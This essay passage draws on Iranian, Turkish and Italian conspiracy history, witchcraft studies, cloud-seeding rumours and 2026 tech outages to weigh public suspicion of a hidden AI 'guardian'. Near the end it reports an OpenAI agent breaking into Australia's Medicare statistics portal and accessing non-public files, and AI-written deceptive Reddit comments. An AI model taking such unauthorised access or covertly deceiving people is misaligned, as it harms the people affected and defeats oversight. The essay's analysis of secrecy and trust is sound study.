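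Abrahamian thinks the worst damage was to domestic politics. People who saw foreign plotters everywhere thought their political opponents were probably foreign agents, so they would not compromise with them. In June 1981, after the Mojahedin, an opposition group, tried to overthrow the new Islamic Republic, Khomeini announced that the CIA was planning to repeat 1953 and that the whole opposition was involved. In six weeks, the government shot over a thousand prisoners, including Jews, Kurds, royalists, Maoists and some apolitical teenage girls who had happened to be on the wrong street.

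The dead also included Bahais, members of a religious minority that began in nineteenth-century Iran. Momen (2004) observes in *Conspiracies and Forgeries* that their enemies at first attacked them mainly on religious grounds, but that accusations of conspiracy became more common in the twentieth century. A forged memoir that circulated from the late 1930s claimed that a Russian diplomat had invented their faith to weaken Iran.

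After the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, Iran blamed Israeli agents inside the country for killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists, according to BBC's *Iran carries out wave of arrests and executions*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025), a joint statement with Amnesty International, reports that the authorities then arrested over 20,000 people. The intelligence ministry called the Bahai faith a "Zionist sect", and officials questioned at least 35 Jews about relatives in Israel. The government had reason to look for spies because the infiltration was real, but it also used that reason to target dissidents and minorities with no connection to the attacks.

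Even a completely benevolent guardian could give governments the same excuse. If everyone knew that the guardian had agents, rulers could accuse their critics of being among them, and the critics would find the charge hard to disprove.

Suspicion also made people passive. An American diplomat noted that Iranians who wanted to be prime minister advertised themselves to the Americans because they assumed Washington would choose. If townspeople thought this way about the guardian, they might petition it about the dam instead of electing a better council.

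The United States and Britain kept their roles in the 1953 Iranian coup officially secret long after they were widely known. Byrne (2013), in *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup*, recounts that the official American history of the period, published in 1989, left out the American role. British officials had worried in 1978 that such a volume would contain "very embarrassing" things about Britain. By the time the CIA formally acknowledged its role in 2013, Iranian bookshops had been selling translations of the agency's own leaked history for over a decade. Byrne thinks the remaining secrecy mostly helped Iranians who opposed better relations with America. He also says Iranians generally reacted well in 2000 when the American government publicly admitted its role. Their reaction is a point in favour of a guardian admitting to an old operation once most people know about it.

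Some of Iran's suspicion had domestic causes. A Tehran professor quoted by Dawn also blamed the lack of press freedom and the Iranian government's secretive decisions. Westerners as well as Iranians exaggerated foreign influence. RealClearBooks' *A Purely Domestic Conspiracy* (2021) argues that Western historians tend to treat foreign decisions as the main cause of events in Iran, which leaves Iranians little part in their own history.

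### Turkey's deep state

Turks use the term "deep state" for secret networks with links to the army and police. Jenkins (2009), in *Between Fact and Fantasy*, traces them to a programme that NATO, the Western military alliance, began in the 1950s. Member states secretly trained small groups to resist occupation if the Soviet bloc invaded. Turkey's officers later turned to enemies at home. In the 1980s and early 1990s, they and other members of the security forces recruited gangsters and former militants to fight the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. Assassins killed hundreds, perhaps thousands, of suspected PKK members and sympathisers.

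In November 1996 a Mercedes hit a truck near the town of Susurluk. The car was carrying a former deputy police chief of Istanbul, a member of parliament, a wanted ultranationalist hitman with false papers from state officials, and the hitman's girlfriend. There were sub-machine guns in the boot. The politician, the only survivor, said the accident had erased his memory of why he was travelling with the hitman. Three inquiries followed, but the security services refused to cooperate, and hardly anyone went to prison.

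Many Turks took the Susurluk scandal as proof that a single hidden organisation was directing events. But Jenkins concludes from the same evidence that the gangs had no central command and sometimes fought one another over money, and that by the 1990s they had little in common except that nobody prosecuted them.

In 2007 police found a crate of grenades in a poor district of Istanbul, and prosecutors began to build a case against an organisation called Ergenekon. They claimed that it had controlled almost every armed group active in Turkey over the previous 20 years, including Kurdish separatists, Marxists and Islamists who were killing one another. Jenkins found the first two indictments, which ran to 4,364 pages, full of contradictions and saw no proof that the organisation existed. But he thought that most of the investigators sincerely believed in it, and that the less evidence they found,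 the more powerful they imagined it to be. Keeley saw the same habit in conspiracy theorists, though the Ergenekon investigators also had the power to arrest people.

Middle East Eye's *Ergenekon* reports that Turkish authorities arrested more than 500 people in the investigation of Ergenekon, an alleged secret organization. One was the television presenter who had first told the public about it. In July 2019 an Istanbul court acquitted the remaining 235 defendants of belonging to Ergenekon because nobody had proved that it existed. But the case also involved real violence, and Bianet's *Second Verdict in Ergenekon Case* reports that the same court gave life sentences to men who had attacked a court and a newspaper.

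Followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, many of them in the police and courts, led the Ergenekon investigation with the support of the governing party. Many of those arrested were opponents of the Gülenists or the party. Forensic analysts later found that somebody had planted incriminating documents on one journalist's computer. The government fell out with the Gülenists and blamed them for a failed coup in 2016, after which many of the accusers went to prison as members of a secret organisation themselves. The journalist Ahmet Şık went to prison twice, first as a supposed member of Ergenekon and later as a supposed propagandist for the Gülenists, whom he had spent years criticising.

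Jenkins also points out that the investigators made little effort to look into the well-documented killings of the 1990s. Similarly, a prosecutor who blamed the guardian for every flood in the country would struggle to establish that it had caused a particular flood.

Blaming the wrong power also left people in danger. Before November 2003, few members of Turkey's counterterrorism police took the threat from Al Qaeda seriously, because most believed somebody else had carried out the 11 September 2001 attacks. That month, Al Qaeda suicide bombers killed 63 people in Istanbul. If a town's officials were sure the guardian decided which dams fell, they might pay as little attention to an ordinary saboteur.

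Jenkins describes Turkey as a place where "much is believed but little is trusted". Some Turks extended this suspicion to natural disasters. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, a newspaper close to the government reported that Americans had caused the earthquake with an underground explosion in order to kill Muslims, and the American embassy had to deny it.

The collapse of the Ergenekon case didn't end suspicion of the state. In 2021 Sedat Peker, a gang leader living abroad, posted videos accusing politicians of working with organised crime. Turkish Minute's *75 percent of Turkey's voters believe mafia boss's allegations* takes its figure from a poll of 2,480 people. The outlet is hostile to the government, so the figure needs some caution. Susurluk had already shown that such links existed, so the figure doesn't measure paranoia. In the same month, Bianet's *Survey shows reach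 of Sedat Peker videos* reported another poll, in which nearly 40 per cent of people either hadn't heard of the videos or didn't care about them.

### Italy, where the suspicious were often right

Italians had good reasons for *dietrologia*, a term derived from the Italian for "behind". The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Suspicion, Italian Style* (2017) explains it as the belief that something is always hidden behind what people are told.

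In December 1969 a bomb in a Milan bank killed 17 people. The police blamed anarchists, one of whom fell to his death from a window of police headquarters. Many people on the left suspected that neo-fascists had planted it, with protection from inside the state, to frighten voters away from the left. In 1974 the writer Pier Paolo Pasolini wrote in a newspaper that he knew who was behind this and other bombings but had no proof. More than thirty years after the Milan bombing, Italy's highest court concluded that neo-fascists were responsible.

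Other suspicions turned out to be justified. In 1981 police found the membership list of P2, a secret Masonic lodge, which named 962 people, including ministers and the heads of the secret services. In 1990 the prime minister confirmed the existence of Gladio, Italy's version of the network that NATO had set up in Turkey. Courts also convicted the head of P2 and two military intelligence officers of misleading the investigation into the 1980 bombing of Bologna railway station, in which neo-fascists killed 85 people. The officers' false clues included a suitcase of explosives left on a train to implicate foreign terrorists.

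Guareschi (2024), in *"We know" and we have the evidence*, argues that this success encouraged people to explain later events in the same way. What critics had dismissed as *dietrologia* became accepted history, so the method seemed to work. The Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group, kidnapped and murdered the former prime minister Aldo Moro in 1978. Its members admitted it and went to prison, but many Italians still think that the CIA or P2 was in charge. Some details remain unclear, and parliament was still investigating the case in 2017. Silvio Berlusconi, whose name was on the P2 list, used the same kind of explanation as prime minister, repeatedly claiming that communist judges were plotting against him.

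Being right about the guardian once could have a similar effect. If a leaked file proved that the guardian had jammed one gate, the people who had said so for years would deserve an apology. They would also have much more influence when they accused it of jamming another gate, even though they might know nothing about that one.

Publishing the files late may not settle much. According to The Spectator's *Was the US involved in neo-fascist Italian terrorism?* (2021), Prime Minister Mario Draghi was still promising to declassify documents on Gladio and P2 in August 2021, three decades after both became public.

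### The Freemasons and the French Revolution

French Freemasonry had tens of thousands of members by 1789, who met in private and swore oaths of secrecy. Some leading revolutionaries belonged. The head of the order, the Duke of Orléans, voted to execute his cousin, the king. In 1797 an exiled priest, Augustin Barruel, claimed that the Revolution was a plot by philosophers, Freemasons and the Illuminati, a Bavarian secret society that the government had suppressed in the 1780s.

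But Masons were on every side of the Revolution, and nothing shows that the lodges directed it. Orléans himself was guillotined in 1793, and most lodges stopped meeting during the Terror. The oaths mainly protected rituals, handshakes and passwords. They worked much like the empty black boxes in the Flight 800 experiment.

Barruel's theory suited royalists and clergymen because it meant that the French had not really turned against the king and the Church. The theory outlived them. In 1940 the Vichy government, which collaborated with Nazi Germany, banned Masonic lodges, and it later published members' names and dismissed many of them from public jobs. Ashraf notes that people in Iran cited the Masons among the reformers of 1905 as evidence that Masons had designed Iran's revolution too, "like the French Revolution". Abrahamian describes a newspaper for Iranian graduates abroad that credited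 Masons and Jews with the American, French and Russian revolutions.

Barruel blamed the order for one very large event, and people later punished the members they could find. A guardian's staff, or even the members of a club that admired it, would be in a similar position if their names were public.

### Why the granary fell on those people

Belief in witchcraft is the nearest real example of people blaming an unseen power for every misfortune. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande of central Africa in the 1920s and described their beliefs in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). Sometimes an old granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade. The Azande knew that termites had eaten the supports and that the people had sat there to escape the heat. They used witchcraft to explain why the granary collapsed when those particular people were underneath.

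The Azande, then, accepted both termites and witchcraft as explanations for the same event. The town might likewise accept the engineers' report on the rusted gate and still blame the guardian for the flood coming on the night of the school concert.

Even the Azande did not blame witchcraft for everything. A man who had lied or committed adultery could not use it as an excuse. A potter whose pots cracked might blame a witch, but his neighbours might think he was a bad potter. So people who believe in an unseen power can still hold one another responsible, at least for things that are obviously somebody's fault.

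The Azande usually accused neighbours, because they thought that witchcraft came from envy and hatred and worked only over short distances. Commoners did not accuse nobles. A sick man's family would put names to an oracle by giving poison to a chicken. They then sent a wing of the dead bird to the person the oracle had identified, who would normally blow water on it and say that he wished the sick man well. This could not establish who was guilty, but it let people go on living next door to each other.

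In *Poverty and Witch Killing* (2005), the economist Edward Miguel studied 67 villages in a district of Tanzania and found about twice as many witch killings in years of drought or flood as in other years, while other murders did not increase. Most victims were elderly women, and relatives typically killed them. Miguel thinks the families' poverty was a large part of the reason, so belief in witchcraft may have affected who was killed more than whether anyone was.

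In *Witchcraft Beliefs and the Erosion of Social Capital* (2016), the economist Boris Gershman used surveys from 19 African countries and found that people trusted others less where belief in witchcraft was more common, even after he accounted for differences between countries, regions and ethnic groups. Children of immigrants to Europe were also less trusting if their parents came from countries where the belief is widespread. In a 2022 study, he combined surveys of more than 140,000 people in 95 countries and territories. About 40 per cent believed that some people can cast curses or spells that cause harm, from 9 per cent in Sweden to 90 per cent in Tunisia. Belief was again more common where trust was lower.

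The figures can't show whether belief in witchcraft or distrust came first. People who have good reason to distrust their neighbours may find witchcraft more believable, and weak courts and police could encourage both. The result for immigrants' children, who grew up in Europe, makes local conditions a less likely explanation, but their parents may have passed on distrust that had other causes.

Witches are also a poor match for a guardian because anybody might be a witch, so the belief gives people a reason to fear everyone they know. A guardian without human helpers would be a single, distant suspect. The Tanzanian killings could even be an argument for announcing that the guardian exists, since a family that blamed it for a flood might not kill its grandmother as a witch.

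Iran is the strongest evidence against that hope. Iranians had a powerful, distant suspect that was in fact guilty, but blaming it did not protect the Bahais or the Jews, whose persecutors accused them of working for it. A guardian that wanted to draw blame away from vulnerable people would probably have to convince everyone that it had no local agents, and it would have no good way to prove this under partial disclosure.

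### Secret services that people trust

In many countries, most people are not suspicious of the secret service they know exists. In a 2019 Gallup poll, 60 per cent of Americans said the CIA was doing an excellent or good job, about the same share as for NASA. In Britain, YouGov asked about the security services' powers in October 2013, a few months after the Snowden leak, which had exposed British surveillance too. Only 19 per cent thought the services had too many powers, while 42 per cent thought the balance was about right and 22 per cent said they had too few.

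These polls don't rule out suspicion of such agencies. Some of the Americans who approved of the CIA must also have been among the majority of voters who believed in a deep state. Approval of a guardian could therefore be high even if many people believed it had secretly interfered in events.

How people see a secret agency also depends on whose side it is on. Most Americans approved of the CIA and mostly saw it as protecting them, but it had overthrown Mosaddeq, so Iranians had good reason not to see it that way. A guardian is supposed to protect everyone, but if it flooded a valley to save a city, the people in the valley might well see it as Iranians saw the CIA.

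Iran, Turkey and Italy are the usual examples because suspicion there became extreme, so they can't show how often a known hidden power makes people this suspicious. NATO's secret networks offer a fairer comparison, because similar ones existed across most of Western Europe. Norway's became public in 1978, when police found a large store of weapons on a shipowner's property and the defence minister told parliament about the network. Norwegians did not become known for seeing plots everywhere. But in Belgium, people suspected the network of involvement in a series of unexplained supermarket raids that killed 28 people, though a parliamentary inquiry found no proof.

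Suspicion seems to have grown most where people had unsolved killings to explain and the state had protected some of the culprits. People could always blame a guardian for unexplained disasters, and nobody could put it on trial, so it would start with some of the Italian state's disadvantages. But Norwegians may also have reacted calmly because they already trusted one another. In the World Values Survey, about seven in ten Norwegians say that most people can be trusted, compared with roughly a quarter of Italians and one in seven Turks.

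A better study would examine what people in every country that had such a network came to believe after learning of it. Historians know of more than a dozen such countries, which is a small sample, but it would include those where the discovery had little effect.

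## What people now blame on AI and other unseen technology

The hidden powers in Iran, Turkey and Italy were people, whereas a guardian would be a machine. People already blame particular disasters, including a recent flood, on technologies they know about but can't see at work.

### Rainmaker and the Texas floods

On 4 July 2025, floods killed more than 100 people in central Texas, most of them in Kerr County. By the next day, people on social media were blaming Rainmaker, a Californian start-up that seeds clouds. Cloud seeding means releasing particles such as silver iodide into a cloud so that more of its moisture falls as rain or snow.

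Rainmaker, a California cloud-seeding company, was working in Texas the week of the flood. According to KFI AM 640's *California Cloud-Seeding Firm at Center of Texas Flood Conspiracy* (2025), it released 70 grams of silver iodide, about the weight of a large egg, two days before the flood and about 125 miles away. The company said the two clouds it seeded dissolved within a couple of hours. PolitiFact describes an X post that used screenshots of a federal document to claim that the seeding took place directly over the flooded areas. Michael Flynn, President Trump's former national security adviser, asked the company to respond.

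The accusers found much of their material in public records. EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods* traced a map that people were sharing to the website of a Texas state regulator. The map showed a rain enhancement project just south of Kerr County that had been running since 1997. This is fairly close to open rule. The openness allowed anyone looking for a culprit to find a weather project near the disaster, but it also allowed the company to reply almost at once with a date and a place.

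Meteorologists rejected the accusation. One of those quoted by CBS News said that cloud seeding can't create even a single cloud, let alone a storm of that size. Another pointed to the steep ground and poor soil of an area long known as Flash Flood Alley. Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* reports that the seeding had effectively no influence on the rain. It also found no evidence that somebody had released water from a dam, which was another rumour.

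The meteorologists' best argument was that cloud seeding is too weak to cause such a flood, which nobody could say about a guardian.

After the accusations, Rainmaker's chief executive, Augustus Doricko, said he and his family had received death threats (KTTZ, 2025). Straight Arrow News' *A flash flood devastated Texas. Conspiracy theories quickly followed* also describes claims about the US military and Bill Gates, and antisemitic theories that blamed Rainmaker and its investors for floods in North Carolina the year before. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, said she had introduced a bill to ban cloud seeding.

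That same month, a man damaged a television station's weather radar in Oklahoma City. An anti-government group called Veterans on Patrol had been encouraging attacks on weather radars, which it believed were weapons for controlling the weather. Damaging these radars makes it harder for forecasters to warn people about storms.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas warned people not to trust online rumours, and the Environmental Protection Agency published an explanation of cloud seeding. The death threats are evidence that false accusations can be dangerous, but they don't show how many Texans believed this one, because a few people can send many threats.

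Insurance Journal (2025) calls such theories a familiar pattern and notes that people also blamed cloud seeding for floods in the United Arab Emirates in 2024. The country's seeding programme is well known, so people there also had something real to suspect.

### If somebody really did control the weather

Geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale, would be a much more powerful technology to blame. One example is spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere to cool the Earth. Nobody does this on a scale that could affect the world's weather, but many people believe the "chemtrails" theory that the white trails behind aircraft contain chemicals that somebody is secretly spraying.

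In *Conspiracy spillovers and geoengineering* (2023), Ramit Debnath and colleagues analysed 814,924 English-language tweets with the hashtag #geoengineering from 2009 to 2021. They found that the chemtrails theory strongly shaped the discussion and became linked to other political subjects in Britain, the United States, India and Sweden. They use "spillover" to mean that conspiracy beliefs spread from one subject to another, which differs slightly from distrust spreading to innocent people.

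They also found that positive emotions in the tweets rose after events related to geoengineering rules, while negative and neutral ones rose after announcements of projects and experiments. People might likewise react better when a guardian publishes its rules than when it publishes its operations. The evidence for this is weak, however, because people who tweet that hashtag aren't typical of the public.

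Online discussion can greatly exaggerate the number of people who firmly believe a conspiracy theory. In an earlier study, Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner estimated that conspiracy theories made up about 60 per cent of social media discussion of geoengineering. In their 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans, only about 10 per cent said the chemtrails theory was completely true, though another 20 to 30 per cent said it was somewhat true.

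Whether people would blame deliberate climate control for every storm is harder to say, since nobody has tried it. The nearest case I know of is close to the flooded town's. On 9 June 1972, researchers seeded clouds near Rapid City, South Dakota. That night, a storm flooded the city, a dam above it failed, and 238 people died. Scientists who reviewed the seeding concluded that it had not caused the flood, but some survivors sued the federal government, which had funded the work. <!-- -->

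Suspicion of the military also has some basis. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to wash out enemy supply routes. After the program became public, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty against using the weather as a weapon.

Scientists could at least estimate how much a real geoengineering programme had changed the chance of a given kind of storm, then tell a flooded town that the programme had made such floods slightly more or less likely. A guardian that chose individual dams would be harder to judge this way.

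### The outages of November 2026

A series of technical failures disrupted email, flights and banking in the United States between 11 and 17 November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports what the companies and the government said about each failure. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) describes what people on social media said instead.

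| Failure | Official explanation | What some people alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and office software, from 11 November | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix | A link to layoffs at Microsoft, or to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive |
| Air traffic control, 13 November | An upgrade that overloaded old equipment | A new AI tool at the aviation authority |
| Payments at JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | North Korean and Russian hackers |

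The claim about the hackers drew on a statement that somebody had forged in the name of the bank's chief executive.

Some people blamed AI, but it was not the main suspect in most of these theories. The most popular theory was that the failures were connected, and many people suspected a cyberattack. In *Could everything be broken?*, Sullivan (2026) interviewed stranded travellers. One wondered whether somebody was waging war by shutting down airspace. Another said the week had made her feel afraid and helpless, and asked whether it was a cyberattack. None of the travellers he quotes accused an AI. This is mildly reassuring about a guardian, but people might blame an AI more often if a government had announced that one was running the world.

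The government said there was "zero" sign that the failures were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had not caused its failure. The other companies had nothing to add when the Associated Press contacted them. After reading Microsoft's denial, a suspicious reader could wrongly take their silence as an admission. A guardian that denied some accusations and ignored others would have the same problem.

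People who suspected AI were also partly right. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in widely used software, and organisations were hurrying to fix them before hackers could exploit them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this work had caused an outage on a classified network at the National Security Agency on 17 November. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) cites a report that experts thought attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused most of the failures. So AI may have contributed indirectly to the failures without attacking anything, and several of them could have had a common cause without anybody planning them.

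A guardian's spokesman would find this distinction hard to explain. If the guardian warned every dam operator about a faulty valve and three of them broke their gates while replacing it, the guardian's good advice would have contributed to three floods, and the headlines would probably not mention the valve.

### Loud accusations and measured belief

PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media, studied posts about six of the failures for Sabin's report. It estimated that suspected bots, or automated accounts, wrote about 30 per cent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. Other accounts wrote the remaining 70 per cent or so, though some of their authors may have picked up the idea from bots. Suspected bots also wrote many of the posts that didn't promote conspiracy theories. During a failure at the software company Workday, they wrote 34 per cent of the conspiracy posts and 27 per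 cent of the rest.

Delay seems to have increased speculation. When Microsoft's outage went into a second day, the number of speculative posts nearly tripled. By then, almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. Some of the increase may have come from more people noticing that their email didn't work, so it doesn't show exactly how much a quick explanation would have helped.

The number of posts is also a poor measure of how many people believe a theory, because some of the posts are jokes. The novelist Stephen King, for example, posted on X that aliens had landed and that this was the real reason the flights were grounded.

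A poll gives a better idea than the posts of what people believed, and it showed more suspicion. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* describes a survey of 1,050 likely American voters on 18, 19 and 22 November. Of these, 46 per cent thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, 28 per cent thought they were a coincidence, and 26 per cent weren't sure. So although social media greatly exaggerated firm belief in chemtrails, it may have understated suspicion about the failures. Many people who posted only complaints about their email probably had suspicions too.

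The 46 per cent probably still overstates firm belief. None of the reported answers gave the failures a shared but innocent cause, so people who rightly doubted that it was all coincidence may have chosen the cyberattack. Suspicion was also respectable that week, when Senator Josh Hawley said it would be the greatest coincidence in history if the failures weren't connected, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, said it was unclear whether somebody malicious was involved.

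YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of Americans were worried about major cyberattacks, but only 27 per cent were very worried. The two-thirds who thought major tech outages had become more common had some reason to, since that week had the most outages in a year.

These figures are some of the best available evidence on the guardian's first question, which is how many people would blame it. Nearly half of voters suspected a plot soon after a run of frightening and poorly explained failures, despite official denials. The suspected plotters were unidentified hackers who might not have existed, and a known guardian would be easier to suspect.

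Some people also acted on their fears. The Kansas Press Association's *Why conspiracy theories thrive during uncertainty* (2026) mentions reports that Americans were stocking up on emergency supplies. That was fairly sensible whatever caused the failures.

Other people tried to profit from the fear. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a rumour that the internet and the banks would shut down on 17 November. The rumour seems to have grown out of a planned test of the national emergency alert system. Anonymous accounts told people that their bank balances would drop to zero and urged them to move their money into cryptocurrency. One popular video listed an "AI takeover" among the possible causes. Such scams would be more convincing if people believed that a guardian could empty their bank accounts.

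### When an AI really was responsible

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct effects as minor but was angry about the delay. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that he raised the matter in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later used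 emails and text messages to show delays and worry among government officials in Canberra.

Albanese directed his complaints at the company rather than the agent, although participants in laboratory studies readily blame the AI itself. Blaming OpenAI may achieve something, because a prime minister can call Altman and pass laws that bind his company. Officials would have nobody to contact about a guardian without an owner, but if it had one, the owner would probably take much of the blame for its secrets.

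Late disclosure also gave people a reason to suspect AI of other things. On 13 November, the day the flights stopped, Coleman (2026) published *The Airports Went Dark*, a newsletter post about the failures at Microsoft and the airports. He believes that AI caused some of them and that the people in charge were not telling the whole story. He admits that he can't prove it, but says nobody can disprove it either, "because the logs belong to the companies". His reasons include the Medicare breach and a report that OpenAI knew about an earlier breach for weeks before telling anyone.

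The argument starts reasonably, since a breach that a company was slow to admit makes another secret accident more believable. But Coleman then treats a series of mundane explanations for earlier airport failures as a pattern, even though old equipment would produce much the same explanations.

The newsletter shows how easily a suspicious person can use a real secret to support an unrelated accusation, as Iranians did with the coup of 1953, though one newsletter can't show how many people reason this way. If a company or a guardian revealed its accidents within days, suspicious people at least couldn't argue that it had hidden accidents before.

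### Calling people bots

Automated accounts are another technology that people know about but usually can't see. Some accounts in any online argument may be bots, so anyone can accuse an opponent of being one.

For *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!* (2021), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge how bot-like 24 Twitter accounts were. Participants who knew Twitter well rated accounts they disagreed with as more bot-like than accounts they agreed with, even when the accounts were clearly human or clearly automated. Less experienced users did not show this bias. Familiarity with the technology therefore didn't prevent partisan accusations, and may have prompted them.

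In *You are a Bot!*, Dennis Assenmacher and colleagues found that Twitter users who accused others of being bots mostly did so to deny that the person they were arguing with was human. They concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on these accusations to find real bots. In a world with a known guardian, "you work for the guardian" could become the same sort of insult. The insult would do less damage than a sincere belief, but an outsider would have trouble telling the two apart.

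People can also fail to notice AI when it is actually being used. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some were written as if by a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft paper, the comments were several times as persuasive as human ones, and no user had raised the concern that AI might have written them.

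When the moderators told the forum's members about the experiment in April 2025, many were furious. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would take legal action. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

This case resembles full concealment followed by exposure. The secret caused no suspicion while it lasted and a lot of anger when it came out, as Pozen would expect. Members were mostly angry about the deception and lack of consent, since hardly anybody could point to harm from a particular comment. They also couldn't easily tell which of their past conversations had been with a machine, unless they checked the list of accounts the moderators published. A guardian that had quietly advised people for years would leave a far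 longer list, and publishing it might expose everyone who had changed their mind after talking to the guardian.

### Meddling that may not have worked

A secret operation can do harm even if it fails, because people may lose trust when they hear about it. One example is Russia's use of fake social media accounts during the 2016 American presidential election. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues combined survey answers with records of what respondents could have seen on Twitter. They found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to the Russian accounts, and most of those users were strong Republicans. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

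News of foreign meddling can still damage confidence. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks gave Americans stories about foreign countries interfering in an election. Even modest interference divided people along party lines. They were more likely to lose faith in democracy when the foreign country had helped the other party rather than their own.

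Together, the two studies suggest that the Russian accounts may have done more damage by becoming known than by persuading anybody. They don't prove it, since they covered different people and different elections, and Twitter was only one part of Russia's campaign. In an experiment after the 2018 midterm elections, Nicolas Berlinski and colleagues found that reading unsupported claims of voter fraud lowered Americans' confidence in elections, mostly among Republicans and people who approved of Donald Trump. Corrections from mainstream sources did not measurably restore that confidence.

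A guardian's silence might therefore do the most harm in elections. Every losing side could plausibly blame the guardian just because it exists, and the winners would have little reason to investigate. A guardian could publicly promise never to intervene in an election, but the promise would help only if outsiders could check that it was kept.

### What people think AI companies are hiding

If people thought that AI companies were already concealing powerful systems, they might be suspicious of a guardian's announcement from the start. The closest polls measure trust in AI companies rather than belief that they are hiding such systems. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, the figure was 55 per cent, so the public's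 distrust doesn't look like ignorance or paranoia.

Someone can distrust a company because it is careless, greedy or too quick to release products, without thinking that it has a secret machine. A direct question about secret machines would need careful wording. AI companies routinely test and use new models before the public can, so a person who agreed that they have stronger systems than they sell would often be right. Agreeing would be little evidence that the person thought one of those systems had grounded the planes.
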